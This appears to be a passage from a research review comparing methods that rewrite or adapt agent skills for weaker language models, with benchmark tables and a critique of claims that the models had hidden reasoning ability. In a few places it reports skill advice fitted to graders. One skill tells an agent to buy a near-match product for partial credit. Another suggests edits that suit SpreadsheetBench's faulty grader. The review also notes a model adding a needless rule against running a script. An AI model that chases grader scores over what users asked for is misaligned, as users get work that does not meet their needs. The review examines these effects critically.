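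The larger models did badly in the shop because they wrote long reasoning before their actions and ran out of steps. Qwen3-14B wrote such reasoning on 97% of its steps, while Qwen3-4B never did. When Yu and colleagues replaced MASA's general advice with a single DeepSeek rewrite, the three larger models fell back to between 7% and 10%. Replacing the task-specific advice instead lowered their scores by at most 5 points. The pattern was less consistent on household tasks, where Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B depended more on the task-specific advice and Qwen3-14B on the general advice.

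To avoid repeating the search, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to produce the final skills in one step. After training only on shopping and search, it beat DeepSeek's single rewrites by 1.5 to 3.0 points on three held-out types of household task. Adding other household tasks to the training raised the advantage to between 7.4 and 13.2 points for the three larger models. Scores fell when the rewriting model had no card, so the card was useful. But the training covered only four models, and the rewriting model may have used the card mainly to identify which of the four it was writing for.

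The search produced very different advice for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on what to do when a shopper's exact colour was missing. Qwen3-4B tended to guess at similar colours, so its skill had an instruction to leave the product at once. Qwen3-8B gave up on products too easily, so its skill had an instruction to buy the closest match, since a near miss "gives partial credit which is better than 0". This is good advice for raising a WebShop score, but a customer who asked for navy blue might not want light blue.

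## Rewriting from failed runs

The log of a failed run shows where a weaker model actually had trouble, which a capability profile can only predict. Suppose an agent fails the March orders task while using a spreadsheet skill. If the log shows that it saved an average of 144, the skill needs a warning about total rows. If the script stopped at a missing package, the skill needs an installation command. In harder tasks, the log may not show what the agent should have done instead. To work that out, some rewriting methods use a stronger model's run on the same task, and others use feedback from an automatic checker or general advice about how weaker models fail.

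### Comparing a strong run with a weak one

Skill Transfer, the method of Lan and colleagues, edits a skill that already works for a strong agent until a weaker agent can use it. It assumes that the strong agent takes useful steps that are missing from the skill. To find them, a language model reads both agents' runs on the same task and turns each run into a list of steps. The model gives each step a broad role, such as setup or validation, and a short label for what the agent did. It labels both runs together so that the same action gets the same label.

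A program then computes the *edit distance* between the two lists, which is the lowest total cost of matching them up in order. A step with no partner costs 1. A matched pair costs 0 if both role and label agree, 0.5 if only the role agrees, 0.75 if only the label agrees, and 1 if neither does. For the March orders, the cheapest match might look like this:

| Strong agent | Weaker agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
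| Setup: inspect the rows | Setup: read the task | 0.5 |
| Execution: compute the average | Execution: compute the average | 0 |
| Output: save `answer.json` | Output: save `answer.json` | 0 |
| Validation: reopen the file and check the value | No matching step | 1 |

The distance is 1.5. Dividing by the seven steps in the two lists gives a normalized distance of 0.21.

Lan and colleagues describe the normalized scale as running from 0 to 1, but two runs of equal length cannot score above 0.5. A mismatched pair of steps adds at most 1 to the distance, whereas leaving both unmatched adds 2, so the distance cannot exceed the number of steps in the longer run. In their example, two five-step runs have a distance of 4, or 0.40 when normalized, which is 80% of the maximum for runs of that length.

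The distance also doesn't measure whether the answer is right. The weaker agent's list would look the same if it had counted the total row and saved 144. So a second language model, the *diagnoser*, reads the details of each step and sorts the differences into five types.

| Gap | Example from the March orders | Usual change to the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | The agent never reopens `answer.json` | Require the step and say when it is complete |
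| Weak step | It checks that the file exists but not what it contains | Sharpen the instruction, forbid the shortcut or make the agent stop at a bad result |
| Extra wrong step | It tries to open the workbook with a plain text reader | Forbid the step |
| Different order | It computes the average before looking for a total row | Reorder the steps |
| Wrong choice of skill | It does not load the spreadsheet skill | Rewrite the skill's description |

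The repair loop uses 20 training tasks. The strong agent gets up to five attempts at each, and Lan and colleagues drop any task it never solves. In each round, the weaker agent runs the remaining tasks with the current skill, the diagnoser looks for gaps that recur across tasks, and a third model edits the skill. A gap qualifies for repair if it appears in at least one failed run or two successful ones. If an edit leaves the number of failures unchanged, the next edit must use a different kind of instruction. If failures increase, the editing model first undoes or narrows the earlier change. After at most six rounds, the researchers keep the version that scores best on 30 separate validation tasks.

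In one case, the first edit added an instruction for GPT-4.1-mini to recalculate its workbooks. The model did so more often, but then treated a recalculation without errors as proof that the work was correct. The diagnoser found this problem in seven failed tasks. In one, the agent had only listed the file's size and date, and in another it had checked row 4 instead of row 3. The diagnoser proposed that the skill require the agent to reopen the saved workbook twice, once to check formulas and once to check values, and to confirm that a cell outside the edited area had not changed.

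### How much the strong runs helped

Lan and colleagues tested two model families, with GPT-5.4 as the strong agent for the GPT models and Qwen3.5-122B for the Qwen models. The table also includes EvoSkill, an earlier system that revises a skill based on the weaker agent's failures, without using the strong agent's runs.

| Tasks passed (%) | No skill | Original skill | EvoSkill | Skill Transfer | Strong agent, original skill |
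|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, SpreadsheetBench | 15.5 | 25.5 | 36.5 | 48.5 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SpreadsheetBench | 48.0 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, SpreadsheetBench | 22.0 | 15.5 | 17.0 | 26.0 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, OfficeQA | 17.1 | 8.6 | 14.3 | 18.6 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OfficeQA | 21.4 | 14.3 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, DABench | 74.7 | 68.7 | 79.3 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
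| GPT-5.4-mini, DABench | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, DABench | 19.3 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 74.0 |

GPT-4.1-mini gained the most, rising from 25.5% to 48.5% on SpreadsheetBench. But in six of the eight rows, the original skill was worse than no skill, so much of the improvement elsewhere only reversed the harm the original skill had done. On average, Skill Transfer scored 12.8 points above the original skill, but only 6.8 points above the better of the original skill and no skill.

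Skill Transfer beat EvoSkill in seven of the eight rows and tied in the eighth. In four of the seven, it led by only two or three tasks. Its lead was much larger for GPT-4.1-mini on SpreadsheetBench (24 tasks) and for the two Qwen models. This suggests that having a strong run to compare with can help, although the two systems differ in other ways.

Lan and colleagues argue that the gains come from making the weaker agent's procedure more like the strong agent's. The distance between the two procedures was smallest with Skill Transfer in seven of the eight rows. But an agent can imitate the procedure and still do worse. On SpreadsheetBench, the original skill cut GPT-5.4-mini's average normalized distance from 0.227 to 0.111, while its score fell from 48.0% to 39.5%. Distance and score also both fell on OfficeQA.

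Some of the gain on SpreadsheetBench may also come from adapting to the grader. The revised skill for GPT-5.4-mini includes a warning against cycling through AGGREGATE, FILTER and similar functions when recalculation fails. In Tank and Nama's example, AGGREGATE led the grader to reject correct formulas, so avoiding it could raise the score without improving the workbook for someone with a full copy of Excel. Other edits supply methods, such as a formula for averaging the last few filled cells in a row.

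The edits also helped on a related test, WikiTableQuestions, where the agent answers a question about a table by writing the answer in a spreadsheet cell. Replacing the original skill with the one adapted on SpreadsheetBench raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 44.4% to 69.2% and GPT-5.4-mini's from 75.6% to 77.6%. Lan and colleagues report no scores without a skill for this test, so the original skill may again have set a low baseline.

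### Advice from a fixed guide

Yang and colleagues put what they had learned from failed runs into their fixed guide, so the rewriting model does not need to see any of those runs. Kimi-K3's rewrites helped the weak models more when it had this guide than when it had only a one-sentence request.

A planning puzzle given to Gemma-4-E4B illustrates the difference. The original skill described four functions that did not exist. Gemma tried to use them and finished without writing a file. Kimi-K3's rewrite from the one-sentence request made clear that the functions were not tools, but it opened with six lines of optional installation commands. Gemma merged these into one command with a stray quotation mark, which hung the terminal for the rest of the run. The rewrite based on the guide had a single command to check whether the package was installed, and it named the tool for writing files. With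 this version, Gemma got an import error, followed the skill's fallback instructions and solved the puzzle.

Skills that Kimi-K3 rewrote using the guide raised Gemma's average score from 2.9% to 17.0%, but the size of this gain is uncertain. When Yang and colleagues reran the original skills unchanged for a later experiment, Gemma scored 10.4%. Measured against that score, the gain is 6.6 points instead of 14.1. The other two weak models' scores changed by less than a point between the two runs. The researchers also derived the guide from failures on the same 103 task-skill pairs they tested it on, so it may work less well on other tasks.

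### Weaker models that revise their own skills

Two of the three weak models did worse after applying the guide to their own skills without any record of a failed run. Yang and colleagues then let each model see its last run and the checker's output before it revised a skill. Each model made five revisions, attempting the same task after each one. Four more models took part, and every model went through the process once with the guide and once without it.

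| Average score (%) | Original skill | After five revisions, no guide | After five revisions, with guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 7.5 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 10.4 | 9.6 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.4 | 31.7 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3.6-flash | 52.3 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 57.8 | 69.3 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 58.2 | 72.3 | 74.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61.2 | 76.5 | 80.0 |

Without the guide, the four models that started above 50% gained between 9 and 15 points. The three that started lower gained at most 2.5, and one of them got worse. Access to its own failed runs therefore seems to help a model only if it is already fairly capable. In the cost-tracking task, for example, Qwen3.5-9B attributed its misplaced formulas to the recalculation script and added a rule against running it.

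Every model scored 2.0 to 5.1 points higher with the guide than without it. Each score comes from a single run per task, and Gemma-4-E4B's baseline alone had changed by more than these gains. The agreement across models is stronger evidence than any one difference. If the guide had no effect and the results were independent, all seven models would score higher with it about once in 128 tries. The results are not fully independent, because all the models attempted the same tasks.

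These scores measure how well a model does when it retries a task with feedback, which is easier than improving a skill for general use. With the guide, Qwen3.5-9B eventually passed the cost-tracking task using a skill that named the correct cells, I3 and I4. That skill would be little help with a different workbook. The researchers banned revisions that gave away the answer, but the ban did not cover values the model could have read in the checker's output.

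Some failures persisted even when the revised skill described the right procedure. Models edited a script without running it again, repeated a call that had already failed, or stopped before writing the file. When a task had several requirements, they sometimes met the one the skill emphasized and dropped the rest. In a task about distances on a map, Qwen3.6-flash's revised skill included instructions to reread the saved answer and recompute the distance. The model passed in four of the five rounds, but in the other it corrected its script and never reran it.

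### When diagnosis helps

A failed run often has several possible explanations, and a model that settles on the wrong one will make a useless edit. *RESKILL* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models repair skills better when they keep track of competing explanations. The same small model performed the task and proposed the repairs.

In one household task in ALFWorld, the agent had to cool a mug and put it on the coffee machine. It cooled an egg instead and kept examining the mug without picking it up. RESKILL recorded two explanations, that the agent had chosen the wrong object and that it had skipped the step of picking up the mug, and gave each a weight of 0.5. The model then proposed several edits and marked which explanations each one addressed. RESKILL scores an edit *q* as

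score(*q*) = Σ *b(h)C(q, h)*,

where *b(h)* is the weight of explanation *h*, and *C(q, h)* is 1 if the edit addresses that explanation and 0 if it does not. An edit telling the agent to pick up the mug before cooling it addressed both explanations and scored 1. The agent succeeded with this edit. Had it failed, the model would have used the new run to update the explanations, and RESKILL would have given weight to any that had newly appeared.

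Deng and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. In *direct repair*, the model reads the failed run and writes one edit. In *hypothesis repair*, it first lists possible causes and then writes one edit. The agents had up to seven repair rounds per task in ALFWorld and four in TextCraft, a game in which players combine ingredients according to recipes.

| Tasks solved (%) | Before repair | Direct repair | Hypothesis repair | RESKILL |
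|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ALFWorld | 16.8 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ALFWorld | 22.6 | 53.3 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 80.7 | 93.8 | 93.4 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TextCraft | 21.1 | 28.5 | 28.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TextCraft | 9.9 | 17.5 | 22.8 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, TextCraft | 47.4 | 48.1 | 49.3 | 50.7 |

Listing causes did not help by itself in ALFWorld, where hypothesis repair did slightly worse than direct repair for all three models. Direct repair works well when the log shows one clear mistake, such as a skipped step. On household tasks that involved cleaning an object, Qwen2.5-3B reached 67% with direct repair and 59% with RESKILL.

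RESKILL helps more when the log supports several explanations or a first edit has failed. In one TextCraft task, the recipe called for "1 spruce logs". Qwen3-4B corrected the grammar to "1 spruce log", and the game rejected the command. Neither simpler method solved the task within the allowed rounds. RESKILL's candidate edits included some about planning and quantities, but it selected one that told the agent to copy item names exactly, and the next attempt succeeded.

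RESKILL beat direct repair by an average of 3.7 points. Most of that advantage comes from Qwen2.5-3B on TextCraft, and without this result the average is 2.1 points.

The gains over the first attempt are harder to interpret, because a task counts as solved if any retry succeeds. If each edit had a 5% chance of producing a success by luck, seven rounds would solve about 30% of the failed tasks. A control group with irrelevant edits would measure this effect. Deng and colleagues also retested each edited skill only on the task that had prompted the edit.

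### Changing the tools as well as the instructions

Some failures are easier to prevent with software than with better instructions. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a strong model change a small model's whole harness, including its prompts, its tools and the code around its tool calls. They sorted failures into five types and matched them with possible changes.

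| Failure | Typical sign | Changes that may help |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The agent picks the wrong tool or writes a malformed call | Hide unneeded tools or combine a common series of calls into one tool |
| Instruction following | It breaks a stated rule or format | Repeat the rule or enforce it in code |
| Knowledge | It guesses at a convention that nobody stated | Add the convention to the prompt or build it into a tool |
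| Long context | It forgets an instruction or repeats a failed action | Shorten tool results or summarize earlier steps |
| Planning and reasoning | It stops early or takes steps that do not serve the goal | Supply a plan or a tool that carries out the plan |

Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly read the small model's failed runs, edited the harness and tested the result, with a budget of $20 per search. For each of seven business tasks, the researchers used 20% of the examples to find changes, another 20% to choose among them and 60% for the final test. The table gives each small model's accuracy before and after the changes.

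| Accuracy (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, general harness | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3-Coder 30B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance auditing | 96.5 | 91.7 → 95.7 | 23.7 → 73.7 | 0.2 → 63.3 |
| Budget approval | 97.3 | 75.0 → 98.3 | 61.0 → 79.3 | 28.8 → 53.7 |
| Stock alerts | 86.7 | 5.0 → 58.9 | 9.4 → 96.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Anomaly detection | 98.9 | 5.0 → 99.4 | 1.1 → 93.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Writing website tests | 85.7 | 9.9 → 98.1 | 31.4 → 93.6 | 0.4 → 22.3 |
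| Website management | 76.7 | 1.1 → 45.6 | 1.1 → 24.4 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Code refactoring | 86.1 | 32.2 → 65.0 | 60.6 → 62.2 | 31.7 → 30.0 |
| Average | 89.7 | 31.4 → 80.2 | 26.9 → 74.8 | 9.5 → 25.0 |

On the budget task, Gemma's new harness gave it a fixed plan and fewer tools, and blocked it from sending the same message to the same person twice. For anomaly detection, the new harness cut more than 40 tools to seven, added a simpler database tool and explained how the database's tables were named. Gemma's accuracy on that task rose from 5.0% to 99.4%.

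Many of the useful changes supplied information that the small models lacked. Of the improved harnesses, 81% addressed missing knowledge, 81% addressed instruction following, and 62% addressed tool use. Ministral, the weakest model, gained least and still failed every stock and anomaly task. Yang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that a harness cannot fully replace missing abilities.

Adaptation worked best when a task followed the same routine each time. The researchers measured how much the routine varied using the edit distance between the strong model's sequences of tool calls on different examples of a task. The more these sequences varied, the lower the small models scored after adaptation (a correlation of −0.96 across the seven tasks). The researchers also built versions of two tasks with more or less variety, and average accuracy fell from 89.1% in the most uniform version to 68.0% in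 the most varied.

With its adapted harnesses, Gemma reached 89% of Gemini's average accuracy at 4% of the cost, about 7 cents per run instead of $1.74. Gemini kept its general harness, so this compares a small model with a tailored harness to a large one without.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the savings repay a $20 search after 13 runs on average. On the budget task, however, Gemma saves only about 20 cents per run, so repaying $20 would take about 100 runs. The researchers ran three searches for each task and model and kept the best harness, which brings the full cost to $60. Repaying that on the budget task would take about 300 runs.

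### Skills that models write from experience

A model can also write a new skill from an agent's past runs. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had five models write skills for six agents in five kinds of task, giving 150 combinations. In 25% of them, the agent did worse with the skill than with none. More than half of these losses were under 2 points, and some may be due to chance because each score is an average of only three runs.

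GPT-5.4 scored highest on SpreadsheetBench without a skill, but the skills it wrote for that test helped agents least on average. The much lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the most useful skills. Qwen3.5-9B could not follow the skill-writing procedure reliably, so Huang and colleagues used it only as an agent.

They also varied what share of the runs given to the writing model were successful. Skills based only on failed runs did worst in all three kinds of task they tested. Failed runs show what to avoid but may contain no example of a method that works. This is less of a problem for systems like EvoSkill, which start from an existing skill.

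It is hard to judge how useful a skill is by reading it. When GPT-5.4 had to predict which of two skills would help an agent more, it was right 46% of the time, which is about chance. When the skills' effects differed by at least 5 points, it was right 16% of the time, so it usually picked the worse one. The better skills tended to explain specific causes of failure, give concrete steps and forbid particular risky actions. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose to 74% when it judged skills by these features, but the researchers had identified the features partly from the same pairs of skills. Asking models to write skills with these features raised scores in all nine combinations of task and agent tested, by 1.6 points on average.

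A skill that looks sensible can push a weak model towards a method it cannot carry out. On SpreadsheetBench, Qwen3.5-9B tended to load a table and write the whole thing back, which could damage the workbook's layout. With a skill, it more often edited cells in place, which preserved the layout better but took more steps. The extra steps gave it more chances to make mistakes, and some skills lowered its score.

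### What each method requires

The methods differ in the information they need and in how the researchers tested them.

| Method | Strong model's runs | Checker's feedback | Who edits | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Strong model | New tasks |
| Yang and colleagues, one rewrite with the guide | No | No | Strong model | The task that the rewriter saw |
| Yang and colleagues, repeated self-revision | No | Yes | The weaker model itself | The same task again |
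| Yang, Zhao and colleagues | No | Yes | Strong model | New tasks |
| Deng and colleagues | No | Yes | The weaker model itself | The same task again |

A company that produces a monthly report needs a skill that works on next month's data, so the tests on new tasks are the most relevant to it. Both of those methods need a strong model to make the edits and a set of past tasks with known answers. Without known answers, the company's only option in the table is a single rewrite with a general guide.

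It is less clear whether the company should also collect a strong model's runs. Lan and colleagues' comparison with EvoSkill suggests these runs help. Yang, Zhao and colleagues found that showing the model that edits the harness successful runs from frontier models did not consistently improve results, though they give no figures. A strong editing model may be able to work out the right procedure from the failed runs alone.

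Repeated testing also requires many runs, while a single rewrite with the guide requires none. With six rounds, 20 training tasks and 30 validation tasks, Skill Transfer needs about 300 runs of the weaker agent for each model and test, plus the strong agent's runs.

Shortening the rewritten skill saves tokens in later runs only if the agent can still work efficiently. In *What Should a Skill Remember?*, Xing, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewrote skills without using failed runs and tested them on 20 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash. One style of rewrite kept the order of steps and the checks but cut the skills to 58% of their length. The agent then used 14% more tokens while working. Such cuts can remove a command or setting that the agent must rediscover by trial and error. When Xing and colleagues instead chose what to keep based on the task and the skill, total token use fell by 7% and the quality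 of the work stayed the same.

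## Does a gain from rewriting show that the reasoning was already there?

When a weaker model does better with a rewritten skill, the rewrite may have removed an obstacle to reasoning the model could already do, or it may have done some of the reasoning for the model. Chen and colleagues favour the first explanation. Weaker models gained most from SkVM's rewriting, and the researchers conclude that on most agent tasks these models can handle the logic but lack non-logical skills, such as producing complex JSON and managing dependencies. Their argument needs four premises:

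1. The rewritten skills changed only the form of the work and its surroundings.
2. Weaker models gained more than stronger ones.
3. They gained more because they had more non-logical problems.
4. What is true of the tasks that the rewrite rescued is true of most tasks.

The fourth goes well beyond the data. A gain is evidence only about tasks that changed from failure to success, and SkVM raised task completion by 15.3% on average. Even if that figure is in percentage points, a model that started at 50% would still fail about 35 tasks in 100, and the gain is not evidence of why those tasks fail.

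### What the rewrites added

Suppose a rewritten skill for the March orders includes an instruction to leave out the total row, and the agent's answer changes from 144 to 90. The agent can evidently add four numbers, divide by four and save the result. But it may still be unable to recognize a total row on its own, which was the hardest part of the task. SkVM's rewrites can both correct a path and give this kind of help, and Chen and colleagues don't report how much of the gain came from each.

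Skill Transfer removed 63 lines from a spreadsheet skill for GPT-5.4-mini and added 79, and Lan and colleagues published every change. Some of the new lines concern procedure, such as reopening the saved file. Many others spare the agent a decision by explaining how to tell the sheet it should edit from sheets that only show an example, or which cell references should stay fixed when it copies a formula, with a ready-made formula to imitate. Another line warns that zero totals in every summary row are suspicious if the source table contains matching entries. An agent needs the same kind of judgement to notice that an average of 144 is impossible.

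Lan and colleagues describe their method as a form of distillation that transfers a strong agent's competence into the text of the skill. If so, at least some of what the weaker agent gains is new to it. They also conclude that procedural failures are largely recoverable, while failures caused by a missing capability are hard to fix. This is plausible, but it becomes circular if the only evidence that a failure was procedural is that a rewrite fixed it.

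The rewrites that Yang and colleagues tested also contain some of the substance of the tasks. In the map-distance task, the revised skill specified the map projection, which the agent would otherwise have had to infer from reference material. The researchers used software to filter out rewrites that gave away answers. It rejected any rewrite that introduced at least one decimal with two or more places, or at least two long identifiers, that appeared in the hidden tests or the reference solution but not in the material given to the rewriting model. This would catch a copied 96.12 but miss the March answer, 90, because it is a whole number. It would also miss a correct method described in words. The rewriting model was told not to include expected answers, but it was not told to avoid explaining how to find them.

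Human-written skills can supply even more. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of investment-management tasks, found the largest gains when a skill included ready-made calculation code, especially in optimization and risk problems that take many numerical steps. In these cases the code does much of the computation, so a higher score is poor evidence that the model could have worked out the calculation unaided.

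Chen and colleagues give two examples, dependency management and complex JSON. Dependency management probably explains none of SkVM's main gains, since those tests appear to have used machines with everything installed. A rewrite could still have prevented a wrong path or a badly formed command. The one JSON failure they describe in detail involved Gemini 3 Flash, which they class as a mid-tier model. They do not count how many of the weaker models' failures involved JSON.

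### Whether weaker models gain more

Weaker models usually have more room to improve, which could explain a larger gain by itself. Chen and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the stronger models gained less because they already handled the tasks competently. One way to adjust for the difference is to divide the gain by the largest gain possible,

*g* = (*s₁* − *s₀*) / (100 − *s₀*),

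where *s₀* and *s₁* are the percentage scores before and after. This is the *normalized gain*, roughly the share of failures that the change removed. If a weak model rises from 40% to 60% and a strong one from 85% to 94%, the weak model gains more points (20 against 9), but the strong model loses a larger share of its failures (60% against 33%).

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking in real data too. In *SkillForgeBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 842 professional tasks in the same harness, with and without a relevant skill. Each task has a list of requirements for the finished work. The strict score counts a task only if the agent meets all of them, and the loose score is the average share of requirements it meets. The table shows the two highest-scoring models and the two lowest.

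| Model | Strict score, without → with skill (%) | Gain (points) | Relative gain (%) | Normalized gain (%) | Gain in loose score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.7 → 40.9 | 19.2 | 88 | 25 | 5.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.0 → 36.8 | 16.8 | 84 | 21 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.3 → 13.3 | 8.0 | 149 | 8 | 5.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.8 → 12.6 | 5.8 | 86 | 6 | 5.7 |

On the strict score, Opus gained over three times as many points as Haiku, but their relative gains were almost equal. Their gains on the loose score were also almost equal. Qwen, one of the weakest models, had by far the largest relative gain. Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that skills widen the gap between models. The gap does widen on the strict score, but all-or-nothing scoring would produce much of this effect even if the models used skills equally well. Suppose a task has eight requirements and a model meets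 each one independently. If a skill raises the chance of meeting each from 80% to 86%, the strict score rises from 17% to 30%. The same 6-point increase from 64% to 70% raises the strict score only from 3% to 6%.

This experiment tested the effect of having a skill, not of rewriting one. The researchers also based the requirements partly on differences between runs with and without the skill, so the skill gave an agent more information about what the grader would check.

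Other results are mixed. In FinSkillBench, skills raised GPT-4.1's score by 0.405, GPT-5.4's by 0.091 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 0.125. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score without skills (0.534). *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* found larger gains for smaller models within three families, but the Nemotron models barely benefited and Kimi K2.6 gained only 7.1 points. Most of the gains in that study came from the part of the score that measures how closely the agent followed instructions. Yang and colleagues saw no clear pattern across their 607 tasks. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills prepared by people improved the scores of all 18 combinations of model and harness, though by different amounts.

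Li (2026) surveyed 124 papers in *Dynamic Agent Skills* and graded the evidence for larger relative gains in weaker models as C on a scale from A to D, meaning that several benchmarks agree but no controlled experiment isolates the cause. Li treats the pattern as a hypothesis because the studies used different harnesses and defined gains differently. The pattern can also reverse. Skills for rare situations may help strong models more, because weaker ones fail to pick the right skill. In one system, transferred knowledge made a weaker model more likely to succeed at least once in four attempts but lowered its average success rate.

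Part of a weaker model's gain may also come from undoing harm caused by the original skill, as it did for Qwen3-30B. That part does show that the model had the ability, but its score without a skill had already shown this.

### When the strong model gets the same skill

If rewriting a skill removes obstacles that mainly affect weaker models, the gap between weak and strong models should shrink when both use the rewritten skill. This prediction can be tested with SpreadsheetBench results from Lan and colleagues, who also gave GPT-5.4 the skills they had adapted for the two smaller GPT models.

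| Tasks passed (%) | Skill adapted for GPT-4.1-mini | Skill adapted for GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent, original → adapted skill | 25.5 → 48.5 | 39.5 → 51.5 |
| GPT-5.4, original → adapted skill | 67.5 → 76.5 | 67.5 → 81.3 |
| Gap, original → adapted skill | 42.0 → 28.0 | 28.0 → 29.8 |
| Gap with no skill | 43.5 | 11.0 |

GPT-4.1-mini closed a third of its gap with GPT-5.4. Lan and colleagues report 55%, but they compare GPT-4.1-mini's score with the adapted skill to GPT-5.4's score with the original skill. GPT-5.4-mini did not close its gap with GPT-5.4. It gained 12.0 points from the skill adapted for it, while GPT-5.4 gained 13.8 from the same skill. Without any skill, the two models were 11 points apart.

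The increase from 28.0 to 29.8 means little, because with 200 tasks chance alone could easily move either gap by 4 or 5 points. GPT-5.4's 81.3% is not a possible pass rate on 200 tasks, so it must come from a different number of tasks or from an average of several runs. The safer conclusion is that adaptation helped GPT-5.4 about as much as it helped GPT-5.4-mini.

Lan and colleagues suggest that the strong model gained because it already performs the added steps, but inconsistently, and the skill makes it more reliable. If so, GPT-5.4 had an elicitation gap too, which is believable given how much Opus 4.7 gained on GAIA from a change of harness. The adapted skills may also contain better methods that help any model, or advice that suits SpreadsheetBench's faulty grader. None of these explanations requires the weaker model to have had unusually good reasoning hidden by bad formatting.

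*SkillAligner* (2026), a system that adapts skills to each request, also helped models of different strengths, from Qwen3-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper argues that strong models may need such adaptation because they are better at following instructions, including ones that do not suit the task.

The remaining gap of 28 to 30 points may be due to weaker reasoning, but the smaller models may also still have had trouble with files and formulas that the adapted skills did not fix. The scores alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

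### Evidence that the ability was there

Some experiments raise a weaker model's score without helping it reason, and these support Chen and colleagues' claim much better than their own main results do. Installing a missing library restored the Qwen models' scores on two tasks, and a higher token limit reversed most of the drop in Claude Haiku 4.5's score under a long JSON schema. On HEAT-24, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 23 of 24 tasks with short instructions but far fewer with longer ones.

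*Stargazer* (2026) reports a similar result for skills. Its agents fit models to astronomical data, and four of them received a skill based on Claude Opus 4.6's successful runs on the easy tasks. Three of the four then passed more easy tasks, with gains of up to 28.3 points, mainly because the skill shortened their work and let them submit an answer before their budget ran out. On the hard tasks, every model's match with the correct solution stayed below 33%, and some weaker models' fits got worse. The skill seems to have revealed an existing ability on easy tasks but added little on hard ones.

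Yang and colleagues' results by type of failure also somewhat support the inference. The table shows how much their guide raised the weak models' average scores compared with rewriting without it. Kimi-K3 was given no failed runs, while the weak models were given their own.

| First failure with the original skill | Task-skill pairs | One rewrite by Kimi-K3 (points) | Five revisions by the weak model (points) |
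|---|---|---|---|
| Tool execution | 51 | +5.6 | +6.5 |
| Instruction following | 35 | +5.5 | +4.6 |
| Context management | 28 | +10.3 | +0.7 |
| Verification | 17 | +0.3 | +10.4 |

With a single rewrite, the guide helped agents that had stopped early, missed requirements or worked on the wrong thing, but did almost nothing for agents that had delivered complete but wrong answers. This pattern would be expected if the guide mainly fixed problems of delivery. However, the verification row covers only 17 pairs, and the effect there ranged from a loss of 13.6 points for one model to a gain of 12.7 for another. The context-management gain may partly come from undoing harm caused by the skill, because the guide describes these failures as cases where the agent succeeded without the skill and failed with it.

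*Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* (Chen and Arifuzzaman) provides the most detailed evidence. It tests whether Claude Haiku 4.5 misses problems in messy data because it cannot detect them or because nothing prompts it to look. In each of its 33 tasks, an agent prepares real datasets that contain traps, such as unconverted units or a source that covers only some of the dates. The score reflects both whether the data are correct and whether the agent warned the user about the traps.

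Haiku ran in a basic harness and in one that adds three stages. Before starting, Haiku writes a short plan that lists the goals, the likely input files and the topics its answer should cover. After it submits an answer, a model reviews the result and a simple check tests its format. Haiku may then have to try again. The new harness gives no more information about the individual tasks than the basic one does.

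| | Average score | Share of traps reported |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, basic harness | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Haiku 4.5, new harness | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, basic harness | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute 57% of Haiku's gain in score to planning, 48% to more tolerant handling of its submissions, and 6% to the review and retry. Tasks on which Haiku got worse subtract 10%. The tolerant handling mattered because in 22 of 147 basic runs, Haiku had wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer of structure, which the basic harness rejected. The researchers could regrade some of these submissions without running the model again, which is as close as any of these studies comes to correcting the format alone. However, they had lost about 70% of the rejected submissions because of their size, and only half of the rest were correct. Regrading would therefore have raised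 the basic score to between 0.74 and 0.84, and the tolerant handling could account for 14% to 71% of the gain.

Haiku wrote its own plans, so no stronger model supplied the missing reasoning. This is good evidence that Haiku had abilities it was not using. But planning is part of the reasoning, so the result supports only half of Chen and colleagues' conclusion. A model with unused reasoning ability can still fail because of its reasoning if nothing prompts it to consider the right question. Such a failure is part of the elicitation gap, even though the repair-only helper could not fix it.

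The new harness also failed to help two weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite stopped after two or three steps in the basic harness and took aimless steps without finishing in the new one. GPT-4o-mini filled its memory with tool results before it could submit a usable answer. Neither model made Haiku's wrapping mistake, so that problem was not a general feature of weaker models. Flash-Lite produced valid output for four groups of tasks when a stronger model divided the work into smaller parts, but not when Flash-Lite had to divide the work itself.

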